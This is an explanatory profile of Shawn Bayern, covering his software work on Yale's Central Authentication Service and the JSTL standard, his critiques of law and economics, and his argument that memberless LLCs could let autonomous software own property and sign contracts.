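# Shawn Bayern: from software engineer to law professor writing on autonomous systems

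## What software did Shawn Bayern build before turning to law?

Shawn Bayern was a software engineer before he became a law professor at Florida State University, and universities in 2026 still handle logins with a system he began in 2001. He now writes on private law, which governs dealings between persons and chiefly covers contract, tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) and property. In his best-known work, he argues that existing company law already lets software hold property and make contracts. Ordinarily only a legal person can do those things, meaning anyone or anything that the law allows to make contracts, own property, sue and be sued. Bayern's argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business entity run largely according to its founding agreement, and in particular on an LLC that has lost its last member.

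Bayern received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Yale in May 1999 and started working for the university the next month. *Shawn Bayern CV* gives June 2003 as the end date for all his work in this period: a research post in the Technology and Planning group of Yale's computing department, the leadership of a programming team for a Java web standard, and several independent projects. He started on the Java standard in May 2001, while still working for Yale.

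### The Central Authentication Service

At Yale, Bayern conceived and developed the Central Authentication Service (CAS), which handles passwords for many web applications on a single server. A university runs dozens of such applications, for tasks like course registration, library loans and payroll, and if each one handles passwords itself, a poorly written or malicious one can leak them. With CAS, applications receive the user's identity but not the password. Yale University's *CAS (Central Authentication Service) Home* describes the design as modelled on Kerberos, an older network protocol in which a central server issues tickets that stand in for passwords.

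Kansas State University's *CAS*, a teaching page from a campus whose own login runs on the system, sets out the exchange. In slightly condensed form:

1. The user opens an application. The application finds no record of a login and redirects the browser to the CAS server, attaching the address to which the user should come back.
2. The CAS server shows a login form, and the user types a name and password there.
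3. If the password is right, the CAS server redirects the browser to the application and attaches a ticket, a string of random characters.
4. The application sends the ticket directly to the CAS server to find out whether it is valid.
5. The CAS server replies, and for a valid ticket the reply includes the username. The application then lets the user in.

The direct check in step 4 provides most of the security. Anyone can type an invented ticket into a browser's address bar, or copy one from an earlier session. The application can't tell a real ticket from a fake on its own, so it checks with the CAS server, which keeps a record of the tickets it issued. In the first version, a ticket worked once, for one user and one application, so a rogue application could not take a ticket issued for its own use and use it to access another one. The server replied in plain text with a line reading "yes"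 or "no" and, under a "yes", the user's Yale ID.

CAS lets users log in once by storing a cookie, a small piece of data, in the browser after the first successful login. When the user opens another application, the browser goes to the CAS server as before, but the server now identifies the user from the cookie and issues a new ticket without showing the login form. At Yale the cookie originally lasted eight hours, or until the user closed the browser.

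The application does very little of this work. It has to redirect a browser, send one request and read a short answer, which a programmer can implement in almost any language. This simplicity probably helped CAS spread as much as its security did.

Apereo's *Introduction*, a history by the foundation that now looks after CAS, dates the start of the project to 2001 and names Bayern as the initial developer. His first version covered only a user logging in to a web application. Some applications also have to use other services on the user's behalf. A webmail page, for example, fetches messages from a mail server, which must identify the user to send the right ones. Version 2.0, which Yale released in 2002, added a standard way for an application to pass the user's login to such a service.

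Yale University's *CAS 3 Architecture* describes version 2 of CAS as "tiny compared to subsequent versions" and adds that its basic features were enough. Yale and Rutgers University began discussing a new version in September 2004, more than a year after Bayern had left. The resulting CAS 3 kept the protocol, the agreed sequence of redirects and tickets, but had a completely new internal structure. Yale moved to the open-source community's version in 2010. Today's CAS therefore retains mainly the protocol from Bayern's work, and much less of his code.

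In December 2006 the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation gave Yale $50,000 for creating CAS and sharing it with others. A committee that included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had chosen Yale and nine other institutions from more than 200 nominees. The announcement, Mellon Foundation's *Recipients of First Annual Mellon Awards for Technology Collaboration Announced* (2006), credits the software with bringing single login to "hundreds of university campuses" but does not mention Bayern.

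Adoption spread beyond universities. Over 1,000 organisations have adopted CAS, including the University of California, Berkeley, the grocery chain H-E-B and Sony Online, according to an undated Internet Identity Workshop page, *CAS*. Rutgers University's *Central Authentication Service (CAS)* describes it as the official standard for every web application that the university hosts locally. Development continues, and Apereo (2026) announced new releases in January and February 2026, with version 8.0 to follow. The University of Hawaii installed the February release on its production login server on 8 March, according to its *UH Login Production Environment Update 2026-03-08* (2026).

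### A standard set of tags for Java web pages

Bayern's other large project concerned dynamic web pages, which a server assembles afresh for each visitor. Java programmers first produced these with servlets, programs that print a page's HTML piece by piece. Wette (2002) explains in *Script-Free JavaServer Pages with the Standard Tag Library (JSTL)* that changing the look of a page therefore required changing a Java program. Sun Microsystems, the company behind Java, offered an alternative called JavaServer Pages (JSP), in which a developer writes an ordinary HTML page and inserts fragments of Java wherever the content varies. These pages tended to contain so much Java that a web designer could no longer work on them.

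Suppose a page has to list the guests at an event. With embedded Java, in the style of 2001, the loop looks like this:

```jsp
<% for (Iterator i = guests.iterator(); i.hasNext(); ) {
     String name = (String) i.next(); %>
  <li><%= name %></li>
<% } %>
```

With the JavaServer Pages Standard Tag Library (JSTL), the set of ready-made tags that Bayern helped to create, it becomes:

```jsp
<c:forEach var="name" items="${guests}">
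  <li><c:out value="${name}"/></li>
</c:forEach>
```

Both versions produce the same list. To write the embedded version, the author has to know what an iterator is and why each item needs converting to text, and remember that the lone brace at the bottom closes the loop at the top. The JSTL loop opens and closes like an HTML tag. The parts in `${...}` are written in a small expression language, introduced with JSTL, for looking up data without writing Java.

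JSP already allowed programmers to define their own tags, but each company wrote a different tag for common tasks such as looping over a list. The Java Community Process's *JSR 52* (2000), the original request for a standard, explains that the designers of JSP had wanted a list of standard tags from the beginning. They dropped all but a few because time was short and they feared standardising features that nobody yet understood well. By February 2000 Sun's engineers thought that further delay would fragment the field. Version 1.0 of JSTL had one library of tags for general tasks such as loops and conditions, and others for databases, XML documents, and the formatting of dates, numbers and translated text.

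Eclipse Foundation's *Jakarta Standard Tag Library* (2020), a later edition of the JSTL specification, notes that many page authors do not know any programming language. The designers had these users in mind even when making small decisions. Looping over a list that does not exist usually causes an error in Java, but the JSTL loop does nothing. The designers chose this because a web form in which the visitor ticks no boxes sends no list of ticked boxes, and they did not want page authors to have to write error-handling code for something so ordinary.

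### Sun, Apache and the reference implementation

JSTL was developed through the Java Community Process, which Sun and other companies used to agree on Java standards. Specification leads from Sun ran an expert group and wrote the specification with it. The process also required a test kit and a reference implementation, a working program that shows how the standard is meant to behave. Bayern led the reference implementation. He also belonged to the expert group, which included companies such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Macromedia as well as individual programmers. The official member list includes Bayern as an individual and does not include Yale.

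Bayern also helped design the specification. The Eclipse Foundation edition credits only him and Hans Bergsten, another individual member, with active involvement in "all design issues". Acknowledgements are usually generous, but these are fairly specific about who did what: Nathan Abramson led work on the expression language, James Strachan guided the group on XML, and Jan Luehe of Sun took over the chapters on formatting and translation. The same edition describes Bayern's team of four, which included Abramson and Luehe, as "turning code faster than the specification could be written".

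The expert group chose to build the reference implementation as open source and asked the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, to host it. An Apache project called Jakarta Taglibs released the code as the Standard Taglib. Sun then used the same code for its official reference implementation, as the release notes in Oracle's *Standard* (2004) confirm. Bayern, a Yale employee, directed the Sun staff and volunteers who wrote the code.

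Set side by side, the release notes and the official record of the specification bear out the remark about speed:

| Date | Specification | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 July 2001 | No public draft | First version enters Apache's repository and goes up for download |
| 12 March 2002 | Public review draft | Beta 1 |
| 17–19 April 2002 | Proposed final draft | Beta 2 |
| 7–20 May 2002 | Final approval ballot | |
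| 21 June 2002 | | Version 1.0 |
| 8 July 2002 | Final release | |

Programmers could try the loop and condition tags eight months before they could read a public draft of the rules. The expert group planned it this way so that people who had used the tags could comment while there was still time to change them.

Java Community Process' *JSR #52 A Standard Tag Library for JavaServer Pages Final Approval Ballot* (2002) shows that Apache cast the only vote against the library in May, although it was hosting the code. Twelve members of the executive committee voted in favour, IBM and Nokia abstained, and Compaq did not vote. Two months earlier, all sixteen members, including Apache, had approved the draft, according to Java Community Process' *JSR 52 Ballot Results* (2002).

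The ballot page gives no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that Apache was in the middle of a licensing dispute with Sun. On 25 March the Apache Software Foundation (2002) announced that Sun had promised to let open-source groups implement Java specifications freely and to give them free access to the test kits. Jason Hunter (2002), who represented Apache on the committee, later wrote in *Big Step Forward in Apache/Sun Agreement* that just before the announcement, Apache's board had resolved to stop implementing, after 90 days, any specification that non-profits could not freely implement under an open-source licence. The two sides settled the terms on the 89th day, in the third week of June. The JSTL ballot took place before then, when Apache had a promise from Sun but no signed licence. Hunter does not mention the JSTL vote, so the link is an inference from the dates.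 There is no sign that Apache objected to the tags themselves, and it released version 1.0 in the same week that the licence dispute ended.

That month, Bayern offered to help the developers of Struts, a popular framework for Java web applications, work with the new JSTL standard. He also edited the section on tag libraries in the first issue of Apache's *Jakarta Newsletter*, which reported the offer (Oxspring, 2002). Struts had its own tags that did many of the same jobs. Craig McClanahan, a leading Struts developer, replied that the project would probably aim to replace two of its tag libraries with the JSTL equivalents.

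The expression language moved from JSTL into version 2.0 of JSP itself, and the main purpose of JSTL 1.1 was to catch up with that change, according to Java Community Process' *JSR-000052 JavaServer Pages (JSP) Standard Tag Library (JSTL)*. Apache was still publishing fixes to its JSTL implementation in 2015, and the Eclipse Foundation, which took over the specification, issued version 2.0 of JSTL in October 2020.

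Bayern also wrote about the technology for working programmers. He wrote the second edition of *Web Development with JavaServer Pages* (2002) with Duane Fields and Mark Kolb, who was also a member of the expert group. The publication date of his own *JSTL in Action* is less clear. He gave it as July 2002 when he announced JSTL 1.0 that June, but the book's copyright year is 2003, as is the date in his CV. Apache Software Foundation's *Standard Taglib*, the home page of the implementation, lists it among three books on the subject, including one by Bergsten.

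### Independent projects

Outside his work at Yale and on the Java standard, Bayern consulted for companies, trained programmers and ran several online services. The largest he names is Time Cave, a website with about 40,000 users that *PC World* listed among the best free sites of 2003.

In 2001 he also built a machine-learning system that played rock-paper-scissors against people online. No strategy can beat a player who chooses at random in the long run, but people are bad at choosing at random. They fall into habits, such as repeating a throw that has just won, and a program with data from enough past games can detect and exploit those habits. Bayern says that the system collected millions of rounds, that several research groups have studied it and its data, and that a doctoral dissertation has drawn on it.

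Several years later the *New York Times* built a game on the system for the front page of its website. Gizmodo's *Try Playing Rock Paper Scissors Against This All-Knowing Computer. You'll Probably Lose* describes a rock-paper-scissors game from the newspaper with two settings. In one, the computer drew on more than 200,000 earlier rounds. In the other, a novice mode, it started with no experience and learned the visitor's habits as they played. The article advises anyone who wants to win to play at random. It credits the newspaper with the game and does not mention Bayern, so the evidence for his part in it is his own CV.

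## How did he become a law professor, and what does he teach and write?

Bayern left software engineering in June 2003 and received his J.D., the standard American law degree, from the University of California, Berkeley in May 2006. The degree usually takes three years, so he probably went straight to law school. According to his CV, he had the strongest academic record in his graduating class and was editor-in-chief of the *California Law Review*, Berkeley's student-edited scholarly journal. He came first in contracts, torts and corporations, which are close to what he now teaches. He also came first in law and economics, the school that explains or judges legal rules by their economic efficiency, and has since spent much of his career criticising it.

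At Berkeley he was a research assistant to Melvin Eisenberg, a contract law scholar. They taught a seminar on contract theory together in Bayern's last term as a student, and later co-wrote a study guide and an article on contract damages.

### Clerkships and academic posts

Bayern has worked in courts, a law firm and government offices, but only as a student or a clerk. In the summer of 2004 he was a student extern for Judge Saundra Armstrong of the federal trial court in northern California. The next summer he spent about two months at Covington & Burling, a Washington law firm, and then interned with the Department of Justice lawyers who handle civil appeals. After graduating he clerked for the summer in the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the federal government in the Supreme Court.

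From September 2006 to August 2007 he clerked for Judge Harris Hartz of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for six states from Kansas to Utah. Law clerks research a judge's cases and often help draft the opinions. His CV lists no work as a practising attorney after the clerkship.

He later wrote a brief to the Supreme Court for a group of contract law professors, in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County*. Drug companies had agreed with the federal government to limit what they charged certain public health providers. The brief argued that a public hospital could enforce this agreement without being a party to it. In 2011 the Court unanimously ruled that such hospitals could not.

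Bayern began teaching full-time in 2007 as a visiting assistant professor at Duke, where his courses included law and economics. He moved to Florida State University in 2009 as an assistant professor. He has been the Larry and Joyce Beltz Professor of Torts since 2013, a year before he received tenure, and a full professor since 2018. He was associate dean for academic affairs from 2019 to 2023, then became associate dean for technology. He spent the 2018–19 academic year as a visiting professor at Northwestern and taught for six summers at Berkeley between 2014 and 2022.

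In his first year at Florida State, the first-year law students chose him as professor of the year, and he won a university teaching award in 2014–15. He also kept programming. In early 2010 he released a free, searchable edition of the United States Code, the collected federal statutes, for the iPhone and iPad. About 35,000 people downloaded it, and some federal agencies adopted it.

### Torts, contracts and business organisations

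Torts and contracts are two of the three subjects Bayern mainly teaches. Torts covers civil wrongs. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist has to pay for the cyclist's injuries. Contracts covers enforceable promises, so a caterer who takes a wedding booking and fails to appear owes the couple damages. *The Domain of Torts* distinguishes contract law, which governs dealings that both sides wanted, from tort law, which mostly governs accidents that neither side wanted.

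The third subject is the law of business organisations, particularly agency, partnerships and LLCs. This law determines who can act for a business, who owns it and who pays its debts. For example, two friends who open a café and share the profits are usually partners, even if they never signed anything, and each can be personally liable for all the café's debts. Bayern concentrates on closely held businesses, which have few owners and no publicly traded shares. His argument about software and LLCs came out of this subject.

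Contracts and torts are largely common law, which judges develop by deciding cases. Much of Bayern's scholarship is about how judges should reason when they do this.

### Formalism

Shawn Bayern's research criticizes "formalism and economic simplifications of the law", according to his page at Florida State University College of Law. His HuffPost author biography, from his years as an assistant professor, already described his recent articles in almost the same words.

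Bayern criticizes formalism in law, which means deciding cases by applying fixed rules or concepts without asking what purpose they serve. One rule he objects to is that a contract forms when one party accepts the other's offer. In the title of a 2015 article, he called offer and acceptance "a needless concept". If two companies negotiate a long document for weeks and sign it on the same afternoon, they clearly have a contract. But it is hard to say which company made the offer, and the answer would rarely matter.

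Economic models can be formalistic too, if a lawyer applies a simple model to a dispute and treats the output as the answer. Bayern (2009) applied that term to economic theories of contract in *Rational Ignorance, Rational Closed-Mindedness, and Modern Economic Formalism in Contract Law*. Bayern (2010) then turned to negligence, the branch of tort law that deals with carelessness, in *The Limits of Formal Economics in Tort Law*.

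Bayern (2018) argues in *Methodological Failures in Leading American Economic Analyses of the Private Law* that much of the reasoning in law and economics is "simply incorrect on its own terms". He says some analyses restate a disputed legal proposition in economic language, while others look at too small a part of the problem or depend on facts that nobody has checked. He also accepts critics' usual objections that people are not as rational as the models assume and that the law has goals besides efficiency, but he does not rely on them.

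### An example: the Hand formula and the neglect of alternatives

Many economists see tort law mainly as a way to get people to behave efficiently. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, an introduction to the field, defines this as keeping the combined cost of injuries and precautions as low as possible. The best-known rule of this kind is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

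B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an injury and L is the size of the loss. Gabriel Weil notes in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that few precautions remove a risk completely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a shop can install a handrail for $400, and the handrail would cut the chance of a $10,000 fall from 6% to 1%. Then P is 5%, P × L is $500, and a shop that doesn't install the handrail is negligent. If the handrail cost $600, the shop could leave it out and owe nothing to a customer who fell. Richard Posner, a judge and one of the founders of law and economics, championed the formula because it seems to require exactly the precautions that are worth their cost.

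In *False Efficiency and Missed Opportunities in Law and Economics*, Bayern (2011) objects that the formula compares an activity only with its absence. An activity can be better than nothing but much worse than something else the same person could have done. In his example, a business can earn $100,000 while unavoidably causing $95,000 of harm to others, or earn $90,000 without harming anyone.

| | Harmful activity | Harmless activity |
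|---|---|---|
| Business earns | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Harm to others | $95,000 | $0 |
| Net gain to society | $5,000 | $90,000 |
| Business keeps under the Hand formula | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Business keeps if it must pay for all harm | $5,000 | $90,000 |

The business can avoid the harm only by giving up the activity, which would cost it $100,000 and prevent $95,000 of harm. Because B is greater than P × L, the business is not negligent and pays nothing. It therefore chooses the harmful activity and makes an extra $10,000. Society ends up $85,000 worse off than it could have been, because other people's $95,000 loss offsets most of the business's $100,000 gain.

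An economist might reply that this calculation overstates B, because a business that gives up the harmful activity can still earn $90,000 from the harmless one. Giving it up therefore costs only $10,000. With B at $10,000 and P × L at $95,000, the business is negligent, which is the right result. But a court would have to find out what else the business could have done. Courts in negligence cases normally ask how carefully the defendant acted, and seldom whether the defendant should have been in another line of work. An economist who makes this reply also concedes much of Bayern's point, since the formula gives the right result only after someone has considered the alternatives.

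A better reply comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who had analysed a closely related problem three decades earlier. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) showed that people who take enough care to avoid being found negligent have no reason to count the harm they still cause when deciding how much of an activity to do. His remedy was strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. In the last row of the table, the business would keep only $5,000 from the harmful activity, so it would choose the harmless one. Weil also argues that strict liability gives people better reasons to choose the right activity, the right amount of it and the right level of care.

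Bayern's example is therefore a strong objection to the Hand formula but a weaker one to law and economics in general. In the same article, he grants that some economic analyses "acknowledge related points" but says the movement as a whole has not understood them well enough.

Strict liability can also create the same problem on the victim's side. Suppose sparks from a railway will burn any crop beside the track. A farmer can plant a $10,000 crop there or an $8,000 crop further away, where it would survive. If the railway has to pay for everything it burns, the farmer does better by planting beside the track, and the whole crop is lost. A court could prevent this by treating the planting as careless, but it would then have to examine the farmer's alternatives. Shavell himself found that no liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity. Economic theory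 can explain the trade-off, but someone still has to find out whose choices matter more in a given kind of accident.

In *Tort Law*, a chapter of his book on law and economics, Bayern (2023) deals mainly with this choice between negligence and strict liability. He concentrates on the model of bilateral precaution, in which both the injurer and the victim can do something to prevent an accident. He also answers the argument that the law should place liability on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. He concludes that economics has made little progress in explaining most of tort law.

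### Contract law and the reception of the 2023 book

In *The Analytical Failures of Law and Economics* (2023), Bayern brings together his criticisms of economic arguments in tort, contract and property law. Nancy Kim reviewed the chapters on contracts for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship. She stresses that Bayern thinks efficiency matters and does not consider law and economics worthless. He argues that its models cannot produce definite conclusions about what the law should be.

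One recurring fault he identifies is "ungraceful degradation". Engineers say a system degrades gracefully if it keeps working, though less well, after a part fails. Bayern argues that many economic arguments instead lose all their force if one assumption is slightly wrong.

His example is a 1977 article that Posner co-wrote about contracts that unexpected events make impossible to perform. Posner and his co-author reasoned that rational parties would design their contract to be efficient, so a court should assign any risk they overlooked the way they would have. Bayern replies that companies negotiate through employees and may give them rigid rules so they need less supervision. These rules can make sense for the company even if they produce some imperfect contracts. A court that "improves" one of these contracts may therefore undo what the company wanted.

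He is harshest about efficient breach, the theory that a party should break a contract whenever it can compensate the other side and still profit. Suppose a seller has promised a machine for $10,000 to a buyer who values it at $12,000, and someone else offers $15,000. The seller can break the contract, pay the first buyer $2,000 for the lost bargain and still be $3,000 better off. Bayern calls the theory "almost entirely wrong" and says that courts have never seriously adopted it. Even Posner rejected it when he could have applied it as a judge. The courts' record is good evidence that the theory does not describe contract law, though it leaves open whether the law ought to change.

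Bayern had made a similar argument against two Florida State colleagues, Mark Seidenfeld and Murat Mungan. Duress is the rule that lets people escape contracts they agreed to under improper pressure. Seidenfeld and Mungan wanted to reduce it to a test for "rent-seeking", meaning attempts to redistribute wealth without producing any. A builder who stops halfway through a job and demands more money might be rent-seeking, or might have run into real extra costs. In *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress*, Bayern (2015) found "much truth" in their argument but did not think they had shown that a simple formula could replace the rule, or that replacing it would serve the goals of contract law.

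Kim's review is enthusiastic, and so are the publisher's endorsements. The strongest is from Eisenberg, Bayern's former teacher and co-author, who calls the book "brilliant" and "path-breaking". Joseph Singer of Harvard concludes, more moderately, that lawyers must add moral and practical considerations to economic ones.

Keith Hylton (2024), a law professor at Boston University, argues nearly the opposite, that economic theory has succeeded in explaining the common law of torts. A supporter of Hylton's view could point out that courts already impose strict liability on activities such as blasting, where careful people still cause serious harm and what matters most is whether to do the activity at all. That rule fits Shavell's analysis well and is harder to reconcile with Bayern's claim that economics explains so little.

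### Restatements and textbooks

Hylton also thinks that the Restatement of torts makes too little use of economic theory. Restatements are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Judges often rely on them, though they are not binding. Bayern has been an elected member of the institute since 2017. He was an adviser on the medical malpractice part of its third Restatement of torts from 2019 to 2024 and on the miscellaneous provisions part from 2019 to 2025.

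Since 2023 he has also served on a committee that drafts essay questions for the bar exam, which most people must pass to practise law in the United States. In 2025 he joined the committee responsible for the LSAT, the admission test for law schools.

Many of his books are for students. *Closely Held Organizations* (2014, second edition 2020) covers partnerships, LLCs and other small businesses, and *Principles and Possibilities in Common Law* (2023) introduces the common law. *Modern Tort Law: Context, Cases, and Materials* (2025) is a casebook, the usual kind of textbook in American law schools, made up mainly of edited court decisions for class discussion. As of 2026 he is under contract to write the eighth edition of Calamari and Perillo's contracts textbook, a book on legal certainty, and *The Fallacies of Libertarianism*.

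## How did Bayern come to write on autonomous systems?

Bayern traces his interest in autonomous systems, meaning software or machines that act without a human deciding each step, to two observations about organisations. He described them to his publisher in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’* (2021). The first concerned a colleague who did not know his own salary. The colleague was due a raise that a computer would apply in a bulk process, and the raise was legally binding even though it is possible that no human ever knew the new figure.

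The second observation was that company law had made LLCs so flexible that one could apparently keep running with no human members. If a computer's output can bind an organisation, and the organisation needs no people, then software can govern it alone.

Bayern gave this account in an interview after seven years of writing on the subject, and it is tidier than the order of his publications. His first essay on autonomous software began with Bitcoin, which he does not mention as a starting point in the interview.

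### Property transfers and Bitcoin

Bayern had already drawn on both of his careers in an earlier paper, *A Formal System for Analyzing Conveyances of Property Under the Common Law* (2010), which described a system for analysing transfers of property. The common law attaches precise and often surprising consequences to the words of a transfer. If an owner leaves a house "to Anna for life, then to Ben", Anna can live there until she dies, and Ben has a future interest that he can sell today. If the owner adds "but if Ben dies without children, to Clara", Ben has an interest that he can lose. The paper did not deal with software owning anything, but it relied on the idea that some legal documents operate much like programs, and Bayern returned to that idea in his later work.

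Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or company controls. The hard part of designing such a currency is stopping people from spending the same money twice. A bank prevents this by keeping the one official record of who has what. With Bitcoin, many computers keep the record jointly. They earn the right to add transactions by doing large amounts of otherwise useless calculation. If two versions of the record conflict, the computers accept the one backed by the most computing power.

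In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) considered who or what could hold bitcoins, at a time when most people writing about Bitcoin were interested in its price. Trading programs already moved enormous sums, but they used accounts in the name of a person or a company, and American banks had to check who their customers were. Spending bitcoins requires only a secret cryptographic key, which a program can store as easily as a person can. Software could therefore earn, keep and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name.

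One of his examples is a program that people might call a computer virus if it didn't do something useful, such as storing backup copies of customers' files. It charges in bitcoins and uses them to pay for the disk space and processing it needs. Another is the software that runs a network of vending machines. It cannot fill a machine itself, but it can hire someone to do the job, check that the work is complete and pay them.

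Bitcoin gave software a convenient and legal way to have money of its own, but Bayern did not think it was strictly necessary for any of this. A program could use a stolen identity to get a bank account, and banks could in principle serve anyone who knew the right passcode. In 1986, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen had also imagined a corporation that bought back all its own shares and so had no owner.

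Holding a key does not give software legal rights, however. A vending-machine program with plenty of bitcoins could not sign an enforceable lease in its own name, or sue a landlord who broke one. And someone hit by a delivery drone might find that the software controlling it had no owner and no address. Bayern suggested that a court could hold the designer liable for negligence and might also seize the software's keys. He saw no reason why the victim should not sue the system itself. But he thought a responsible designer would do better to put the software inside a company.

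His other 2014 essay on Bitcoin, *Dynamic Common Law and Technological Change*, is about how private law should classify bitcoins. Most lawyers who had written about the currency dealt with tax, securities regulation and money laundering. Bayern used Bitcoin to show that new technology can expose weaknesses in rigid legal concepts, continuing his criticism of formalism.

### The zero-member LLC

In the first Bitcoin essay, Bayern approached the idea of a company without members through a dispute about partnerships. The standard American partnership statute defines a partnership as "an association of two or more persons", but under its procedures a partner's departure can leave only one. Two experts, Robert Hillman and Donald Weidner, had debated in print whether the partnership then survives. Bayern, who thanks Weidner in the essay, went further and asked why a business of this kind needs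 any owners if it can manage with one.

An LLC can lose all its members in ordinary circumstances. Suppose two parents put the family's assets into one. When the first parent dies, the other becomes the only member. The operating agreement, the contract that sets the LLC's internal rules, gives the children 30 days after the second parent's death to decide whether to become members. During those 30 days the LLC may have no members, but nobody would expect it to lose its property. Bayern uses the term "zero-member LLC" for an LLC that continues after its last member has gone.

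He presented a fuller version of the argument in June 2015 at *The Man and the Machine*, a conference at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. The *Stanford Technology Law Review* published it that year as *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*. The *European Journal of Risk Regulation* also published it in a 2016 special issue with the same name as the conference. In July 2016, St. Gallen and the University of Munich held a two-day symposium on what his idea would mean in other countries.

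Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique in four steps:

1. A person files the state's paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions the software determines.
3. The person transfers to the LLC any equipment that belongs to the system, along with any intellectual property rights in it.
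4. The person withdraws and leaves the LLC with no members.

Lawyers would dispute little in the first and third steps. One-member companies are now common, though lawyers a few generations ago considered them a loophole, and LLCs routinely own equipment and copyrights. The fourth step carries most of the legal risk, because many statutes require an LLC with no members to wind up.

Bayern relies mainly on two statutes. The first is the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model law. Bayern (2019) writes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that more than twenty states base their LLC laws on it. Under section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves once it has gone 90 days in a row without a member. Section 110(c) lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, including the one that lets a member ask a court to dissolve the company for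 fraud or oppression. The 90-day rule is not on the list, so Bayern concludes that it is only a default, which the founder can override in the operating agreement.

The second statute is New York's. Under section 701(a)(4), an LLC that loses its last member has 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

Neither statute settles whether an LLC can remain without members permanently. The RULLCA argument depends on an omission that Bayern acknowledged in 2014 might be an oversight. New York's legislature expressly let founders choose a different length of time, but the word "period" fits a temporary gap better than a permanent arrangement. The drafters of both statutes probably had something like the family LLC in mind. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, doubts that courts would let an LLC stay memberless for good.

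If even one state's courts accepted the technique, a founder could form the LLC there and do business elsewhere. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal organisation. A Florida court would therefore apply New York law to decide whether a New York LLC needs members.

Bayern (2016) also offers a way around statutes that do require a member. The founder creates two LLCs and gives both an operating agreement that puts the software in control. The founder then makes each LLC a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each LLC still has one member, so a rule about memberless companies does not apply. Corporate statutes often stop companies that own each other from voting their shares, but Bayern found no similar restriction for LLCs.

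Ordinary corporations are less suitable for other reasons. The model corporate statute requires directors to be human beings. It lets shareholders agree to replace many of the usual arrangements, but having no shareholders is not among the permitted changes.

### Why give a business away?

A founder who withdraws from a profitable company gives up the profits. Bayern's early explanation for why anyone would do this was that people's motives vary. Some programmers would do it for the technical challenge, and customers might help pay for a service that would charge them less because it had no owners taking profits. He pointed out that many grocery stores are co-operatives and many hospitals are non-profits. The Bitcoin essay also cites his 2009 opinion piece in favour of non-profit financial services.

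His later examples depend more on commitment. In *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), a book that developed the argument further, Bayern imagines a publisher that wants an independent program to license its authors' works. The authors have more reason to trust the program if the publisher has no legal power to change its decisions. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, describes a wealthy founder who wants to preserve a digital archive forever and does not trust future employees to follow the plan.

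Both founders need to give up control permanently. If a founder stays as the only member, the software can still run the company, but by default the founder can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money. This permanence is part of what worries critics such as Lynn LoPucki, who thinks companies without human controllers would be dangerous.

### Agreements as algorithms

The second step of the technique requires a contract that lets software make decisions. Bayern defends this step in the 2015 article by claiming that "agreements are isomorphic with algorithms". An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can follow, and "isomorphic" is a mathematical term for having the same structure. He means that an enforceable agreement can attach legal consequences to anything an algorithm does, as long as people can tell what it did.

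Contracts already contain conditions. For example, a seller might promise to deliver goods only if it has enough stock. A programmer would write this as an if-statement, an instruction that the computer carries out only when a test is true. Contract law sets no general limit on how complicated the test can be. The parties could agree that the seller must deliver if a certain program prints "yes", however long that program is.

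Such arrangements are common. An electricity company's software reads a meter and issues a bill, and the customer owes the money even if no employee has looked at the bill. Business owners sometimes agree to divide their income by formulas so complex that no one involved understands every detail. Bayern also points to older examples, such as a trust that pays for a pet's care after its owner dies. The person who creates the trust is in effect writing a program for other people to carry out.

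The main requirement is that the software's output be verifiable, which in the economic theory of contracts means that someone can prove it to a court. A program that keeps a reliable log of its decisions would meet this requirement, but even a sophisticated program would fail if it left no record. Courts also refuse to enforce contracts that are too vague, and the work of Lauren Scholz, a Florida State colleague, suggests that an open-ended promise to follow software might be too vague. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make the operating agreement as specific as necessary.

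"Isomorphic" is probably too strong a word. In mathematics, the match has to work in both directions, and many contracts contain terms that can't easily be turned into code. A promise to use "reasonable efforts", for example, leaves a judge to decide later what was reasonable. But the zero-member LLC requires only that the founder be able to put an algorithm into an agreement.

### How a vending-machine company could sign a lease

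Suppose Ruth owns a group of vending machines, and her software chooses locations, orders stock and sets prices. She wants the software to carry on without her, and it will need to rent space for new machines. (The vending machines come from Bayern's 2014 essay, but Ruth, the landlord and the figures are invented.)

Ruth forms Corner Snacks LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement provides that the company will sign any lease the software approves, that the software's log is the official record of its decisions, and that the company will not dissolve for lack of members. The software's rule for leases is to pay no more than 15% of expected sales:

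```
if (monthlyRent <= 0.15 * expectedMonthlySales)
    acceptLease();
```

She transfers the machines, the rights in the software and some money to the company, and withdraws.

A year later, a landlord offers a spot in a train station for $300 a month. The software predicts monthly sales of $2,500, which makes the limit $375, so it accepts the lease electronically in the company's name. Corner Snacks LLC is now the tenant, and neither Ruth nor the software is a party to the lease.

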